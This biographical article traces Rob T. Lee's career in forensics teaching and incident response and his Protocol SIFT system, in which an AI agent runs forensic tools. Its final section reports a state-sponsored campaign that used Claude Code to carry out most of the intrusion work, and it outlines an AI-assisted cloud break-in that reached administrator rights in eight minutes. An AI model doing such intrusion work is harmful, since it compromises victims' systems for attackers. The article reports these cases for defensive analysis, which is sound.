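# Rob T. Lee: a career from Air Force computer crime investigation to AI security

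## Air Force investigations, government work and Mandiant

Rob T. Lee is an American digital forensics investigator and teacher. Since November 2026 he has been the first Chief AI Officer of Dragos, a company that protects the computers running power grids, water plants and other industrial sites. Dragos (2026) announced the appointment on 4 November, so biographies that call him Chief AI Officer of the SANS Institute are out of date. SANS is an American organisation that trains and certifies computer security professionals. Lee taught there for more than two decades, and for most of that time he also worked as an investigator elsewhere.

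Digital forensics means recovering and interpreting traces on computers to establish what happened, to a standard that others can check. Incident response means finding, containing and removing an intruder from a computer network. Practitioners usually treat the two as one discipline, DFIR, because a team can't reliably remove an intruder without knowing where the intruder has been. The two aims can still conflict, since a network's owner wants the intruder removed immediately and an investigator may want to keep watching.

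Rob T. Lee is easy to confuse with Robert M. Lee, the founder and chief executive of Dragos, who is now his boss. Both served in the Air Force and taught at SANS, and Rob T. Lee often appears in print as "Rob Lee". On the podcast We're In!, in the episode *The Offense Catch-Up Game*, Rob T. Lee said that his nickname, "the Godfather of DFIR", began when Robert M. Lee used it on stage at a forensics summit. He said he resisted it for a long time, until his publicists told him to use it.

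### The 609th Information Warfare Squadron

In Modus Create's *Conversations with Chief Innovators Ep 9* (2025), Lee recalled studying astronautical engineering at the Air Force Academy and hoping to launch things into orbit, until a problem with his colour vision ruled out space operations. He said he took up side projects instead and got into trouble for, among other things, email spoofing (forging the sender's address on a message). By his account, senior generals traced the work back to him and offered him a chance to join the Air Force's new information warfare squadron.

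The squadron itself is much better documented. Slayton (2021) writes in *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* that the Air Force ordered the formation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron in August 1995, under the 9th Air Force at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, dates its activation to the following month. Its commander was Walter "Dusty" Rhoads, a fighter pilot, and its operations officer was Andrew Weaver, who had written the Air Force's main paper on information warfare. They picked eight others, and only five of the ten had a background in computers or communications. In April 1996 the squadron took a three-day course in computer networking. That summer it bought commercial training because the military's own courses were too scattered to be much use.

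The 609th was responsible for defending the networks that air commanders relied on and attacking an adversary's. Rhoads estimated that attack took 70 percent of its time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Old Lessons, “New” Domain* (2013). Most of the publicity concerned defence because secrecy rules barred any discussion of the offensive side outside a secure room, as Rhoads explained in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012).

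At Blue Flag 1998, an annual Air Force exercise, the squadron's attackers overwhelmed its defenders. They downloaded the air tasking order, the plan that assigns aircraft to missions, before the staff had transmitted it. According to Slayton, a National Research Council committee that observed the exercise criticised the squadron for requiring members to serve on defence before they could move to offence, because the committee thought defence was the harder job. The squadron did better against real intruders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, hackers who spent a month attacking Defense Department networks in February 1998 breached none of the installations that the 609th defended. The Air Force's leaders nonetheless decided that June to close the squadron to save money and posts. It shut in mid-1999, and most of its work passed to the Air Intelligence Agency.

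Lee's biographies disagree about his role in starting the unit. RSA Conference's *Rob T Lee*, a speaker profile, says he "founded" the Air Force's first cyber warfare unit, while Dragos and SANS Institute's *Rob T. Lee* call him a founding member. The claim that he founded it does not hold up. Slayton credits Rhoads, Weaver and Major General Kenneth Minihan with making the case for the squadron, and in Lee's own account generals invited him into a unit that others had set up. "Founding member" is reasonable but a little loose. Slayton lists the backgrounds of the first ten members but names only the two leaders, so Lee could have been one of the ten or a junior officer who arrived as the team grew.

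Calling the 609th "first" also needs some care, because the Air Force already had a computer emergency response team and an Information Warfare Center by 1993. Healey (2012), in *Claiming the Lost Cyber Heritage*, explains that the 609th differed by combining attack and defence in direct support of a fighting command, and he thinks it was probably the first such unit anywhere.

### Computer crime at AFOSI

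Lee then moved to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Office of Special Investigations* (2012) describes AFOSI as the Air Force's felony-level investigative service since 1948. AFOSI had started investigating computer crime in the 1970s, about two decades before its Army and Navy counterparts, but it had few specialists. GCN (1996), a trade paper for government computing staff, counted 21 full-time computer crime investigators worldwide, 12 of them at Bolling Air Force Base in Washington.

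Most of their cases began with the Air Force Computer Emergency Response Team in San Antonio. When that team suspected an intrusion had broken the law, it called AFOSI, and the two monitored and recorded the hacker's activity until they had enough evidence for a case. Response and forensics were in tension here because gathering evidence meant letting the crime continue.

The method went back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll, who ran computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, investigated an unexplained 75-cent charge and found an intruder. Jim Christy of AFOSI was among the first officials to take Stoll seriously, and saw the need to let the hacker continue. Stoll and the FBI planted dummy files to hold the intruder's attention. The hacker spent an hour reading them, long enough for a telephone trace to Germany. The man, Markus Hess, had tried to enter about 450 systems for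 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

By the 1990s the division of labour was more formal. Senate staff described in U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) how the Air Force sent two groups after hackers broke into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research site in New York. Security experts assessed the damage and secured the systems, while AFOSI computer crime investigators worked beside them. The intruders had left a "sniffer", a program that records users' names and passwords as they log on. With these, the hackers could return posing as legitimate users, so an investigator who relied only on the login records would have blamed the wrong people.

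Much of the other work was preparing documents that had to hold up under scrutiny. In a 1998 statement to another investigating unit, an agent of the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI) described the evidence the American side was handing over about break-ins to Air Force computers and explained the case. Route Fifty's *AF Computer Forensics Lab nabs criminals, byte by byte* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had that year turned AFOSI's forensic laboratory into one for all three services and left AFOSI in charge. AFOSI also looked for patterns across its cases. Slayton notes that in 1999 it found that most of the previous year's "root" intrusions, in which the hacker gained full control of a machine, had followed from a failure to obey security policies or act on published warnings. It judged only 13 percent definitely unpreventable.

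Only one sentence describes Lee's own part in this work. He led a team that conducted "computer crime investigations, incident response, and computer forensics", according to Forensics Wiki's *Rob lee*. The same words appear in the podcast's notes and in Qwoted's *Rob T. Lee*, a profile on a service that connects journalists with experts. All three appear to repeat one text, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The claim is plausible, although a team would have been small in a branch of a couple of dozen people.

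### Moonlight Maze

Lee told We're In! that he had investigated state-backed intruders since 1998 and had been part of the investigation into Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and research networks that investigators linked to Russia.

Independent accounts make Lee's claim plausible but don't confirm it. Warner, in *US Cyber Command’s First Decade*, writes that Defense Department network administrators spotted the intrusions in 1998, and that Michael Vatis of the FBI described the wider series of break-ins to Congress in 1999. Healey credits the Air Force's emergency response team with a significant role. That team supplied most of AFOSI's computer cases, so an AFOSI investigator could easily have worked on this one. But Lee's biographies give no date for his move to AFOSI, and the account of his work on the case is his own.

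He also said that Moonlight Maze led to the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, the forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. But John Campbell, the task force's first commander, traced it to Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Defense Department networks and left harmless marker files to prove it. At a meeting afterwards, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, asked about 30 people who was in charge, and nobody was. Campbell's group had a charter ready by the summer of 1998, and the task force started work at the end of that year.

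The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) points to a longer series of events that began in the late 1980s. Moonlight Maze may well have added urgency, but the push for a task force had begun with the exercise.

### Contracting and the intelligence agencies

After the Air Force, Lee worked for government contractors, including ManTech. The older biographies list three jobs from these years: technical lead of a team that discovered vulnerabilities and developed exploits, head of a cyber forensics branch, and head of a group that wrote forensic and security software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it, so the first job was offensive work or close to it. Such work is also useful training for an investigator, because someone who has written an exploit has a fair idea of what traces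 it leaves.

The sources are less clear about who he did this for, and their wording has grown stronger over time. The oldest version, on Forensics Wiki, says he worked "with a variety of government agencies" in law enforcement, defence and intelligence. Dragos and SANS now write that he served with the NSA and the CIA. RSA Conference goes further and says he held offensive cyber roles within those agencies. Lee himself briefly summarised his work to Modus Create as AFOSI, "government contractors, and incident response startups".

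These could all describe the same years. A contractor may work inside an agency, hold its clearances and take part in its operations, and Lee told We're In! that he had worked on the offensive side in the US government. "Served in" suggests employment, but the more detailed accounts describe contracts. He most likely did technical work for intelligence agencies as a contractor, though the secrecy of such work makes this hard for an outsider to confirm.

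### Mandiant and the advanced persistent threat

Lee next joined Mandiant, a company hired to investigate break-ins at other organisations. Sources also differ on his title there. A profile that the blogger michaeldo7996 reposted as *Profile of an IT forensics professional* in February 2010, while Lee still worked at Mandiant, calls him "Director and IT forensics expert". Dragos and SANS now give his Mandiant title as Director of Threat Intelligence and Threat Hunting. He may have held both titles at different times, or the newer one may describe the old job in current language. The plain "director" is best supported, since the 2010 profile dates from his time there. Forensics Wiki says he was a director for four years, and Qwoted says five.

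Mandiant specialised in the advanced persistent threat, or APT, a skilled, well-resourced intruder, often working for a state, who stays in a network for a long time. Unlike a thief who may take credit card numbers and leave, an intruder who wants to read a company's plans for years will keep several ways in, and closing one of them mostly just warns the intruder. The responder therefore has to work out the full extent of the intrusion, quietly, before removing any of it. Lee would have known this approach from AFOSI, where agents also watched before they acted, though their aim was prosecution.

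In 2010 Mandiant published *M-Trends: The Advanced Persistent Threat*, the first of its M-Trends reports on the intruders it found in its clients' networks. Lee was one of several authors. His Dragos and SANS biographies mention only this first report, but according to his RSA Conference biography he co-wrote "early M-Trends reports".

Lee told We're In! that as Mandiant prepared its first APT report, people in the security community were afraid and warned that the company could not name China because that was classified. He answered that Mandiant's staff were "staring at it" in their clients' networks. Government analysts had learned of Chinese intrusions through secret sources, so the many people in the field who had held clearances might reasonably fear repeating a secret. Mandiant, however, had found the evidence on its customers' own machines. Lee said he and his colleagues came to see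 exposing such intruders as part of their duty. This is his recollection from some fifteen years later, and it portrays his own side as the bold one.

In the Dragos announcement, Robert M. Lee speaks of Rob T. Lee's "25 years at SANS". Rob T. Lee said on the podcast that for nearly 20 of those years he was a contractor who taught for SANS and then went back to work in the field. He became a SANS employee, as an executive, only about four years before the interview. His time at the contractors and at Mandiant therefore overlapped with his teaching.

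### Advisory work

Lee is also a technical advisor to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the federal court that rules, largely in secret, on government requests to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. Its judges must decide questions that depend on how networks and software behave. SANS, RSA Conference and Dragos all list the position, but only Dragos dates it, to 2018. All three have employed Lee or hosted him as a speaker, so their agreement adds little to his own account.

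According to Dragos, he has also served on the Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation. Two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, convened the commission, which is not a government body. "Force generation" is the military's term for recruiting, training and equipping people. Rhoads and Weaver had a similar task on a smaller scale in 1995, when they had to staff a squadron and, as Rhoads put it, nobody knew what a cyber warrior was.

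## Teaching digital forensics: timelines, FOR508 and the SIFT Workstation

Lee gave his first SANS talk in December 2000, at an evening session of a conference SANS then called Capitol SANS. In a later post for SANS, which Forensics Wiki dates to December 2011, he recalled demonstrating mac_daddy.pl, a script he had based on a tool called mactime. Such tools list, in chronological order, the times a computer stores for its files. Much of his teaching over the next two decades grew out of that exercise.

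### From file times to timelines

A file system, the part of an operating system that keeps track of files, stores timestamps for each file. Windows disks have four, which examiners abbreviate to MACB: when the file's contents were last modified, when the file was last accessed, when its index entry was last changed, and when it was created (its "birth").

The timestamps on a single file rarely reveal much, but an examiner can list every timestamp from every file on a disk, one per line, and sort the list chronologically. If an unfamiliar program appears at 02:10 and hundreds of documents in one folder have access times in the following minute, the examiner can't yet conclude that the program opened them, but knows where to look next.

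Timeline analysis predates Lee's work on it. *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline* (Guðjónsson, 2010) traces the technique to the Coroner's Toolkit, a set of programs that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1999. One program, grave-robber, collected file times, and another, mactime, sorted them. Brian Carrier later developed both for the Sleuth Kit, a free collection that examiners still use. Carrier's manual for mactime, *MACTIME(1)*, lists Farmer's version first and Lee's mac-daddy second. SANS's *FOR508 Brochure* therefore overstates Lee's part when it credits him with pioneering timeline analysis "as early as 2001". He was an early developer of the method and probably its most persistent teacher. By his account, everyone who has earned SANS's main forensic certification since that first talk has had to answer questions on timelines.

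File times can also mislead. In *Exercises in Forensic Analysis*, Binde (2004) examined a floppy disk for that certification and found a program for hiding data in the unused space at the ends of files. Text inside the program gave its build date as 15 July 2003, but the disk listed the file as last modified on 14 July. Binde thought someone had probably built the program on another machine and copied it over. Someone could also have altered the dates, but Binde found no evidence of that.

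Guðjónsson lists more routine problems. An antivirus scan can reset the access time of every file it opens, and Windows Vista and Windows 7 stopped updating access times to improve performance. A system usually keeps only the latest time for each kind of event, so people overwrite evidence as they keep using the machine. An intruder can also run timestomp, a program that falsifies the four Windows timestamps.

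### Guðjónsson's log2timeline

Kristinn Guðjónsson needed a subject for a SANS research paper and discussed ideas with Lee. On the log2timeline project page, he credits Lee with the idea of a single tool that would read many kinds of artifact (a trace left by a system or program) and merge their times into one chronological list, known as a super timeline. Guðjónsson then designed and wrote the tool.

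Others had been working towards the same thing. In the first release announcement, SANS's *Artifact Timeline Creation and Analysis*, Guðjónsson mentions Harlan Carvey's scripts for individual Windows artifacts and Ex-Tip, a framework that Mike Cloppert released in May 2008 and then stopped maintaining. Lee's contribution was to see that these tools belonged in one maintained program and to find someone to write it.

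The first version read 12 formats, including web browser history, shortcuts to recently opened documents, the Recycle Bin and the records Windows keeps of programs it has run. Each format has its own input module, which converts times to a common form, seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. An output module then writes the list. To add another format, a programmer only has to write another input module.

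Guðjónsson's announcement used an invented case in which an employer suspects "Joe" of reading two confidential documents and deleting one. Before running anything, the examiner asks what the employer wants to know, which data could answer that, how to extract the data, and what the data would mean. File times might show that somebody opened a document. Shortcuts in Joe's folder could link this to his account, and the Recycle Bin might still hold the deleted file.

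A super timeline is also harder to falsify, because someone who changes a file's times must then deal with the log entries, the Windows registry (the system's database of settings) and perhaps the records of a firewall they can't reach. There was less evidence that it saved time. Guðjónsson cites a test by Olsson and Boldt in which people solved a hypothetical case in 14 minutes with a similar tool and 45 minutes with a well-known commercial one. But the case concerned activity in a particular period, which suits a timeline, and he acknowledged that reliable comparisons were scarce.

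The main drawback of super timelines is their volume. In his 2011 tutorial, Lee congratulates readers on their first super timeline and tells them "now you get to analyze thousands of entries!" The next article in the series, SANS's *Digital Forensic SIFTing*, recommends narrower timelines because full ones overwhelm people. *Timeline2GUI*, a 2019 paper, offered a viewer and practice cases because super timelines were still too complex to use without help. Plaso, a Python rewrite, has since replaced Guðjónsson's original program.

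Lee also studied how Windows changes each of a file's timestamps when a user copies, moves or edits it. Examiners need to know this to interpret a timeline. In *Finally... Timeline Analysis Links* (2011), a blogger employed by New York State called this research the most useful part of Lee's slides from a Defense Department conference. The blogger had no evident stake in Lee's reputation, so this comment is better evidence than most of the praise in his biographies.

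### Lee's web-server case

In one case in Lee's tutorial, someone may have attacked a web server at an unknown time. Lee limits the timeline to three sources: the disk's master file table, which holds timestamps for every file; the logs of Microsoft's web server software; and the Windows event logs, which record events such as logons.

The examiner first finds where the relevant part of the disk copy begins and opens it read-only. One log2timeline command then reads all three sources into one file, and a second program sorts the entries and keeps only those within a range of dates.

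Lee gives the commands without results, so the following entries are illustrative. At 02:14:07 the web log shows a visitor sending data to an upload page. A second later the file table shows a new script in the website's folder. At 02:15 the same visitor requests that script, and at 02:16 the event log records a new administrator account. An upload or a new account can be routine on its own, but in order the four entries look very much like a break-in. They also give the examiner a start time and an address to search for on other machines.

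The choice of sources depends on Lee's assumption that the attack came through the website. An intruder who got in with a stolen password might leave little in the web logs, so the examiner would need the wider timeline.

Lee marks one setting, the time zone of the machine under examination, as a "Critical Failure Point". Some Windows artifacts, including the device installation log setupapi.log, store times in local time, and the program needs the correct time zone to convert them. For a machine on the American east coast, the correct value is EST5EDT, which accounts for daylight saving, because EST alone means five hours behind UTC all year.

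Suppose setupapi.log on a New York computer shows that a USB drive was plugged in at 14:05 on a day in July, and another artifact shows that someone opened a secret file at 18:30 UTC. New York is four hours behind UTC in July, so the drive was plugged in at 18:05 UTC, 25 minutes before the file was opened. An examiner who chose EST would get 19:05 UTC and conclude that the drive was plugged in 35 minutes after the file was opened. The examiner might then dismiss the drive as irrelevant, and the finished timeline would show no sign of the error.

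### FOR508

Lee taught these methods mainly in FOR508, a six-day SANS course. SANS originally numbered it Track 8, and Binde took it in October 2003, when it was called "System Forensics, Investigations and Response". Binde's assignment was to identify an unknown program, examine a whole system and discuss the legal issues.

Law remained prominent in the course for years. Lee's *Draft Forensic Common Body of Knowledge* (2008) set out what an examiner should know, beginning with who may investigate, how to preserve evidence and how to testify. Its six legal headings reappear word for word in SANS's 2010 catalogue, *Forensics Curriculum*, as the topics of a full day on law. By then the course was called "Computer Forensic Investigations and Incident Response" and had added the super timeline and the collection of evidence from running machines.

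There was also too much material for one class. In joshsevo's forum thread *SANS Courses 408 & 508*, a SANS teacher explained that SANS had split the original course in two. FOR408 covered the basics and Windows artifacts, which left more room in FOR508 for intrusions.

The course was next renamed "Advanced Computer Forensic Analysis and Incident Response", and its focus shifted to state-backed intruders, known as the advanced persistent threat, whom Lee was then encountering at Mandiant. In SANS's *New Incident Response and Digital Forensic Techniques Countering the Advanced Persistent Threat*, he described new material on finding unknown malware and on examining a computer's memory, where an intruder's program may be visible even if it leaves little on the disk. Students also learned to inspect hundreds of machines over a network, because copying every disk in a large breach had become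 impractical. From August 2014 each student received a temporary licence for software for this remote inspection, according to SANS's *F-Response Enterprise now in FOR508 Advanced DFIR* (2014).

By March 2018, when Ascend's *Into the Rabbit Hole* described an engineer's preparations for the class, the course title included "threat hunting", the search for intruders who have not triggered an alarm. The course is now called "Advanced Incident Response, Threat Hunting, and Digital Forensics", with forensics moved from the start of the title to the end. It no longer includes a day on law. SANS's *FOR508* lists Steve Anson and Mike Pilkington as authors instead of Lee, and the section on timelines now ends by covering AI agents that help with the analysis.

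### The 2012 antivirus test

For the 2012 version, Lee had a realistic intrusion staged for students to investigate. He described it that April in SANS's *Is Anti-Virus Really Dead?*. His team built a company network whose fictional employees had email, social media accounts and backstories, and kept it in use for more than a year. The machines installed security updates automatically and ran a McAfee security suite with antivirus and intrusion prevention. A firewall allowed only email and web traffic. Lee also included some common bad habits, such as using the same administrator password on every machine.

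Two professional attackers, John Strand and Tim Tomes, followed Lee's script. They got in through a deceptive email, spread to four machines, including the one that controlled the network's accounts, and stole documents, email and password data. Their custom malware contacted them every 32 seconds in what looked like ordinary web traffic. They also used publicly known hacking tools, some undisguised. McAfee's software raised no alert during the attack, though it promptly stopped an undisguised attack program that the team ran to check that the software was working.

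McAfee examined the logs and found virus definitions more than 200 days old. It also recommended optional rules that would have blocked or reported some of the activity. Lee replied that his attackers had tested their malware against current definitions. By his account, McAfee agreed that current definitions would not have detected the malware either, and that the extra rules would have slowed the attack but not stopped it.

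The test is good evidence that two skilled people could evade this product as many companies installed it. Lee also wrote that any rival would have done about as badly. He did not test that, and he noted that Microsoft's free antivirus program detected the custom malware that McAfee missed, which counts against his claim. SANS also had a course to sell, and after a breach at the New York Times, its *Anti-Virus is not enough to defeat APT groups* cited the test to promote FOR508. Students benefited because they got disk and memory copies from an intrusion whose every step their teachers knew.

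### FOR500 and the certifications

FOR408 began in 2009 as a course in "Computer Forensic and E-Discovery Essentials". Lee told We're In! that he designed it with police officers in mind, most of whom had no computer science degree. He compared artifacts to fingerprints and DNA, saying a detective doesn't need to be a geneticist but must know what a DNA match can establish and what to ask of the laboratory. He did not want a class that merely taught people to press a button and print a report.

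He therefore grouped artifacts by the question they help investigators answer. One group shows whether someone ran a program, and sometimes whether they started it from the taskbar or the desktop. Others show which files a person opened or which websites they visited. Lee believes such habits amount to a fingerprint and make it "nearly impossible" to mistake one user for another, but he offered no error rate, which a court would want. Habits can help show who was at the keyboard, but the comparison with DNA greatly overstates how reliably they do so.

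The 2010 version ended with a murder-suicide investigation and a mock trial. SANS renumbered the course FOR500 in 2017. *FOR408 Windows Forensic Analysis has been renumbered to FOR500 Windows Forensics Analysis* explains that the class had been at an intermediate level since 2013 and skipped the basics. That is hard to square with Lee's assurance that a newcomer only has to accept a mouse and keyboard. A determined police officer may well manage, but the course has become harder than the one Lee first designed. SANS's *FOR500* still lists him as an author.

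Each course prepares students for an exam from GIAC, a certification body affiliated with SANS. FOR500 leads to the GIAC Certified Forensic Examiner (GCFE), which according to GIAC covers the collection and analysis of data from Windows computers. FOR508 leads to the GIAC Certified Forensic Analyst (GCFA), which covers intrusions, memory, timelines and attempts to hide evidence. Lee told Legal Talk Network (2021) that passing such an exam is like graduating from basic training.

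### The SIFT Workstation

The SANS Investigative Forensic Toolkit (SIFT) Workstation is a free Linux system loaded with forensic tools. It usually runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Lee created it for FOR508 to show that an investigator could handle a serious intrusion without expensive software. He chose the tools and made them work together, though other people wrote most of them. The system now has more than 200 tools, including the Sleuth Kit for disks, Plaso for timelines, Volatility for memory and RegRipper for the Windows registry.

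SIFT protects evidence mainly by keeping the examiner from changing it. The examiner works on a copy of the disk and opens it read-only. In Lee's web-server case, another option stops any program on the copy from running, which matters when the disk may contain malware. The examiner can also compute a hash, a short value that changes if one character of the evidence changes, and compare it with the hash computed at the start. Binde did this with the floppy disk. An opposing expert can repeat the whole analysis with the same free tools.

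According to a SANS history, SIFT began in 2007 in virtual machines that teachers were building for their classes. Some accounts date its release to 2008, which may refer to the first public download. Wesemann (2010) announced version 2.0 on 26 March 2010 in *SIFT2.0 SANS Investigative Forensics Toolkit released*. Lee posted the details as robtlee in *SANS SIFT Workstation 2.0 Released*, and a reader replied that he already had version 2.0 from a class the previous July. Demand was so high that downloads failed for days.

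SIFT was unusual because it came as a ready-made virtual machine with an accompanying course. SANS called version 2.0 "the first of its kind" in a press release, which is true only in that narrow sense. Free collections of forensic tools already existed, and SANS itself was giving students one of them, the Helix disc, that year.

SANS (2014) announced SIFT 3.0 as a complete rebuild by an international team and reported more than 100,000 downloads. The number of users was probably a good deal lower, since people download new versions and, as in 2010, retry failed downloads. Another redesign in November 2017 let users install and update the system with a single command. Lee created SIFT, but others have maintained it for years, and SANS credited Erik Kristensen and its forensics team when it later moved SIFT to a newer version of Linux.

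SANS last updated the SIFT download on 26 March 2026. Its page, *SIFT Workstation*, quotes a user at Brazil's national prosecution office who calls SIFT essential there because budgets are tight. The page distinguishes the standard system from Protocol SIFT, an experiment in which an AI agent operates the tools.

### Lee's reputation and his job at SANS

According to his SANS biography, Lee coined both "DFIR" and "CTI", or cyber threat intelligence, meaning organised knowledge of attackers, their methods and their aims. The biography gives no date or first use for either term. Lee's antivirus post of April 2012 mentions complaints in "the DFIR community", as though readers would know the term, so the date of 2014 in an unpublished Wikipedia draft is certainly too late. Forensics and response were already paired in the title of the course that Binde took in 2003.

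Lee may have been the first to abbreviate it, and he and SANS clearly helped to spread it. Without a dated early example, though, the only support for the claim is his employer's statement. The claim about "cyber threat intelligence" is weaker, because several people could easily have combined those words independently.

The biography also credits him with training more than 100,000 professionals. Even 20 classes of 50 students a year would come to only 25,000 people over 25 years, so the figure probably includes people who took courses he wrote or who watched him online.

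Lee has also received some recognition from outside SANS. The Wikipedia draft lists two Forensic 4:cast awards, Digital Forensic Examiner of the Year in 2009 and a place in the DFIR Hall of Fame in 2020. By October 2021, Legal Talk Network was also introducing him as the "Godfather of DFIR", a compliment from his friendly colleague Robert M. Lee that had become a publicity line.

Robert M. Lee's phrase "25 years at SANS" is right if it counts from that first talk in 2000. By his own account, Rob T. Lee was a contractor for most of that time. His byline on a 2009 SANS post, *Digital Forensic SIFTing*, supports this by listing him as a principal consultant at Mandiant. According to his 2025 interview with We're In!, SANS hired him as an employee in about 2021. In October 2021, he was SANS's chief curriculum director, and Legal Talk Network introduced him as still running his own consulting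 business.

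## Testing AI agents as forensic investigators

Lee built the first version of Protocol SIFT over a weekend, according to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026). Protocol SIFT's AI agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. Lee argues that attackers who use AI move faster than human responders, so defenders need comparable speed, which an agent running forensic tools can provide.

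### How fast the attacks are

Lee's main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations. Lee writes in *Introducing Protocol SIFT* that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only four to six points in each intrusion. The group connected the agent to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that lets language models call outside tools. Lee was already building the same setup for defenders.

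The campaign is good evidence that an agent can do most of an intruder's work, but it doesn't show how long it takes to get from break-in to takeover. Lee and SANS use several other figures for that, most of which appear together in the brief for Find Evil!, a hackathon that SANS ran in 2026. Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!* reproduces the brief.

According to the brief, an attacker using AI can go from first access to "full domain control" in under eight minutes. A domain is the group of accounts and computers that an organisation manages together, so controlling it means controlling nearly everything. The figure probably comes from Brucato and Clark's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026), which describes a real attack that their company, Sysdig, observed in November 2025. Sysdig's security chief also presented the case at [un]prompted, an AI security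 conference where Lee spoke (Handelman, *8 Minutes to Admin. We Caught It in the Wild*, 2026).

The intruder in that case found working credentials in publicly readable storage, then replaced the code of a small cloud program that had administrator rights and used it to create a new key to an administrator's account. This took eight minutes and gave the intruder control of one Amazon cloud account, not a company's domain. The evidence that AI was involved is indirect but fairly strong. For example, the intruder wrote elaborate code very quickly, and one script referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist.

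Tests on actual domains have taken longer. Cato Networks (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to attack a laboratory network, and the agent's fastest complete takeover took 40 minutes. Horizon3 reports that NodeZero, the automated attack tool it sells, took full control of a practice network in 14 minutes. Lee and the brief credit NodeZero with "full privilege escalation" in 60 seconds, but neither identifies the test. Gaining administrator rights on one machine is only a step towards controlling a network, so both NodeZero times could be right.

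The brief also cites a figure of seven minutes from the security company CrowdStrike (2023). This was the year's fastest "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. The average was 79 minutes. CrowdStrike measured intrusions in general, so the seven-minute record is weak evidence about AI. It was also out of date by the time of the hackathon, because CrowdStrike (2024) had reported a breakout in 2 minutes 7 seconds.

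The weakest figure is the claim that AI-driven attacks run 47 times faster than human ones. At the 2025 RSAC security conference, Lee attributed it to MIT research, according to ITPro's *RSAC Conference day three* (2025), and the hackathon brief does the same. But in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee explains that SANS calculated it. SANS took 60 to 79 minutes as the human time and concluded that AI was 120 to 158 times faster, which implies that the AI needed 30 seconds. It then halved the result "to keep the figure conservative" and published 47. Half of 120 to 158 is 60 to 79, so the arithmetic as Lee describes it doesn't produce 47. The human benchmark also resembles CrowdStrike's breakout times, but a breakout is a different task from gaining administrator rights in a test.

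Lee's argument holds without the 47 figure, because an attack that takes 8, 14 or 40 minutes is still much faster than an investigation that takes days.

It is less clear that defenders must match that speed. Lee told Cyber Magazine (2026) that teams without AI agents can't keep up with AI-aided attackers "regardless of their technical skill". But a 14-minute investigation that began at the moment of the break-in would finish after an eight-minute takeover. Many of Brucato and Clark's recommendations, such as temporary credentials and narrower permissions, work by preventing the takeover and don't depend on a fast investigator. Speed matters more after the takeover. The intruder in their case went on to collect stored secrets and rent an expensive computer at the victim's expense, and a faster response could have cut that short. Lee is modest about the progress so far, saying "We've just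 stopped losing quite as badly", though he reports that Protocol SIFT reduced one kind of memory examination from 90 minutes to 12.

### How Protocol SIFT works

The analyst types a question in ordinary English. Claude Code, running on the SIFT Workstation, chooses a forensic tool, works out the command and runs it. It then reads the output and either runs another tool or writes a report, which the analyst checks against the raw output.

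Lee gives the example of asking an agent to parse a disk's master file table and find "persistence mechanisms" established on 10 February. A persistence mechanism is anything that lets an intruder keep access, such as a program that starts whenever the computer does. The agent first runs MFTECmd, which turns the file table into a readable list. It then runs RECmd to search the registry for settings that start programs automatically, and compares the timestamps.

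Suppose the file table shows that an unfamiliar program appeared at 02:14 on 10 February, and the registry shows that a key that launches it changed a minute later. The file alone would show only that the program was on the disk. The registry entry adds a probable explanation of how the intruder meant to return. An experienced examiner would also check both, but would have to remember the commands for each tool.

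In Lee's second hypothetical example, the agent examines a copy of a computer's memory using two programs that list processes (running programs). One reads the operating system's list, and the other searches the memory for traces of processes. If only the search finds a process, malware may be hiding it, but the process may also have ended. The process in Lee's example also has an open connection to an outside address, which makes it less likely that it simply ended. The agent then looks for injected code and saves a copy of the process for study.

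Commands often fail in this work, so Lee added what he calls the "Ralph Wiggum Loop". When a tool returns an error, the agent reads the message, changes its approach and tries again until it succeeds or reports what stopped it. An examiner needs to know which searches failed, because a failed search can otherwise look like one that found nothing.

Lee guards against invented evidence mainly by requiring conventional tools to produce the evidence. The model may only direct those tools and interpret their output, and it may not summarise raw data directly. The system also logs the model version, the prompt, the tool and its output so that another examiner can retrace each step. The log makes errors easier to find, but the model can still misread genuine output.

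The published version is also simpler than Lee's description suggests. It consisted of Claude Code with a file of instructions, a file of permissions and five files describing forensic skills, according to *find-evil*, vinayvobbili's account of a hackathon entry. Much of its discipline therefore depends on the model following written instructions.

Lee tried the system with more than 40 students. He reports that two-thirds reached findings meaningfully faster. The other third struggled, he says, because they had spent a decade or more memorising commands and found it harder to say what they wanted. He gives no figures on the accuracy of the students' findings.

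### The 14-minute demonstration

Lee presented Protocol SIFT at [un]prompted in San Francisco in March 2026. The conference drew more than 700 people in person and 1,500 online, according to wkandek (2026). Lee typed an instruction to "find evil", and the agent produced a forensic analysis of a computer's C drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. SANS Institute (2026) gives the same time for a demonstration at RSAC that year, so the two figures probably come from a single run.

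How long a human would take is much less certain. Conference Intel's *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation*, an automated summary of the talk, gives two to three days. SANS Institute gives three days in its description of Lee's keynote, but its hackathon announcement gives "a week or longer" as a possible time. A later SANS page gives one day of an analyst's time. None of these estimates comes from timing a person examining the same disk, so the demonstration supports the claim that the agent was much faster, but not any particular ratio.

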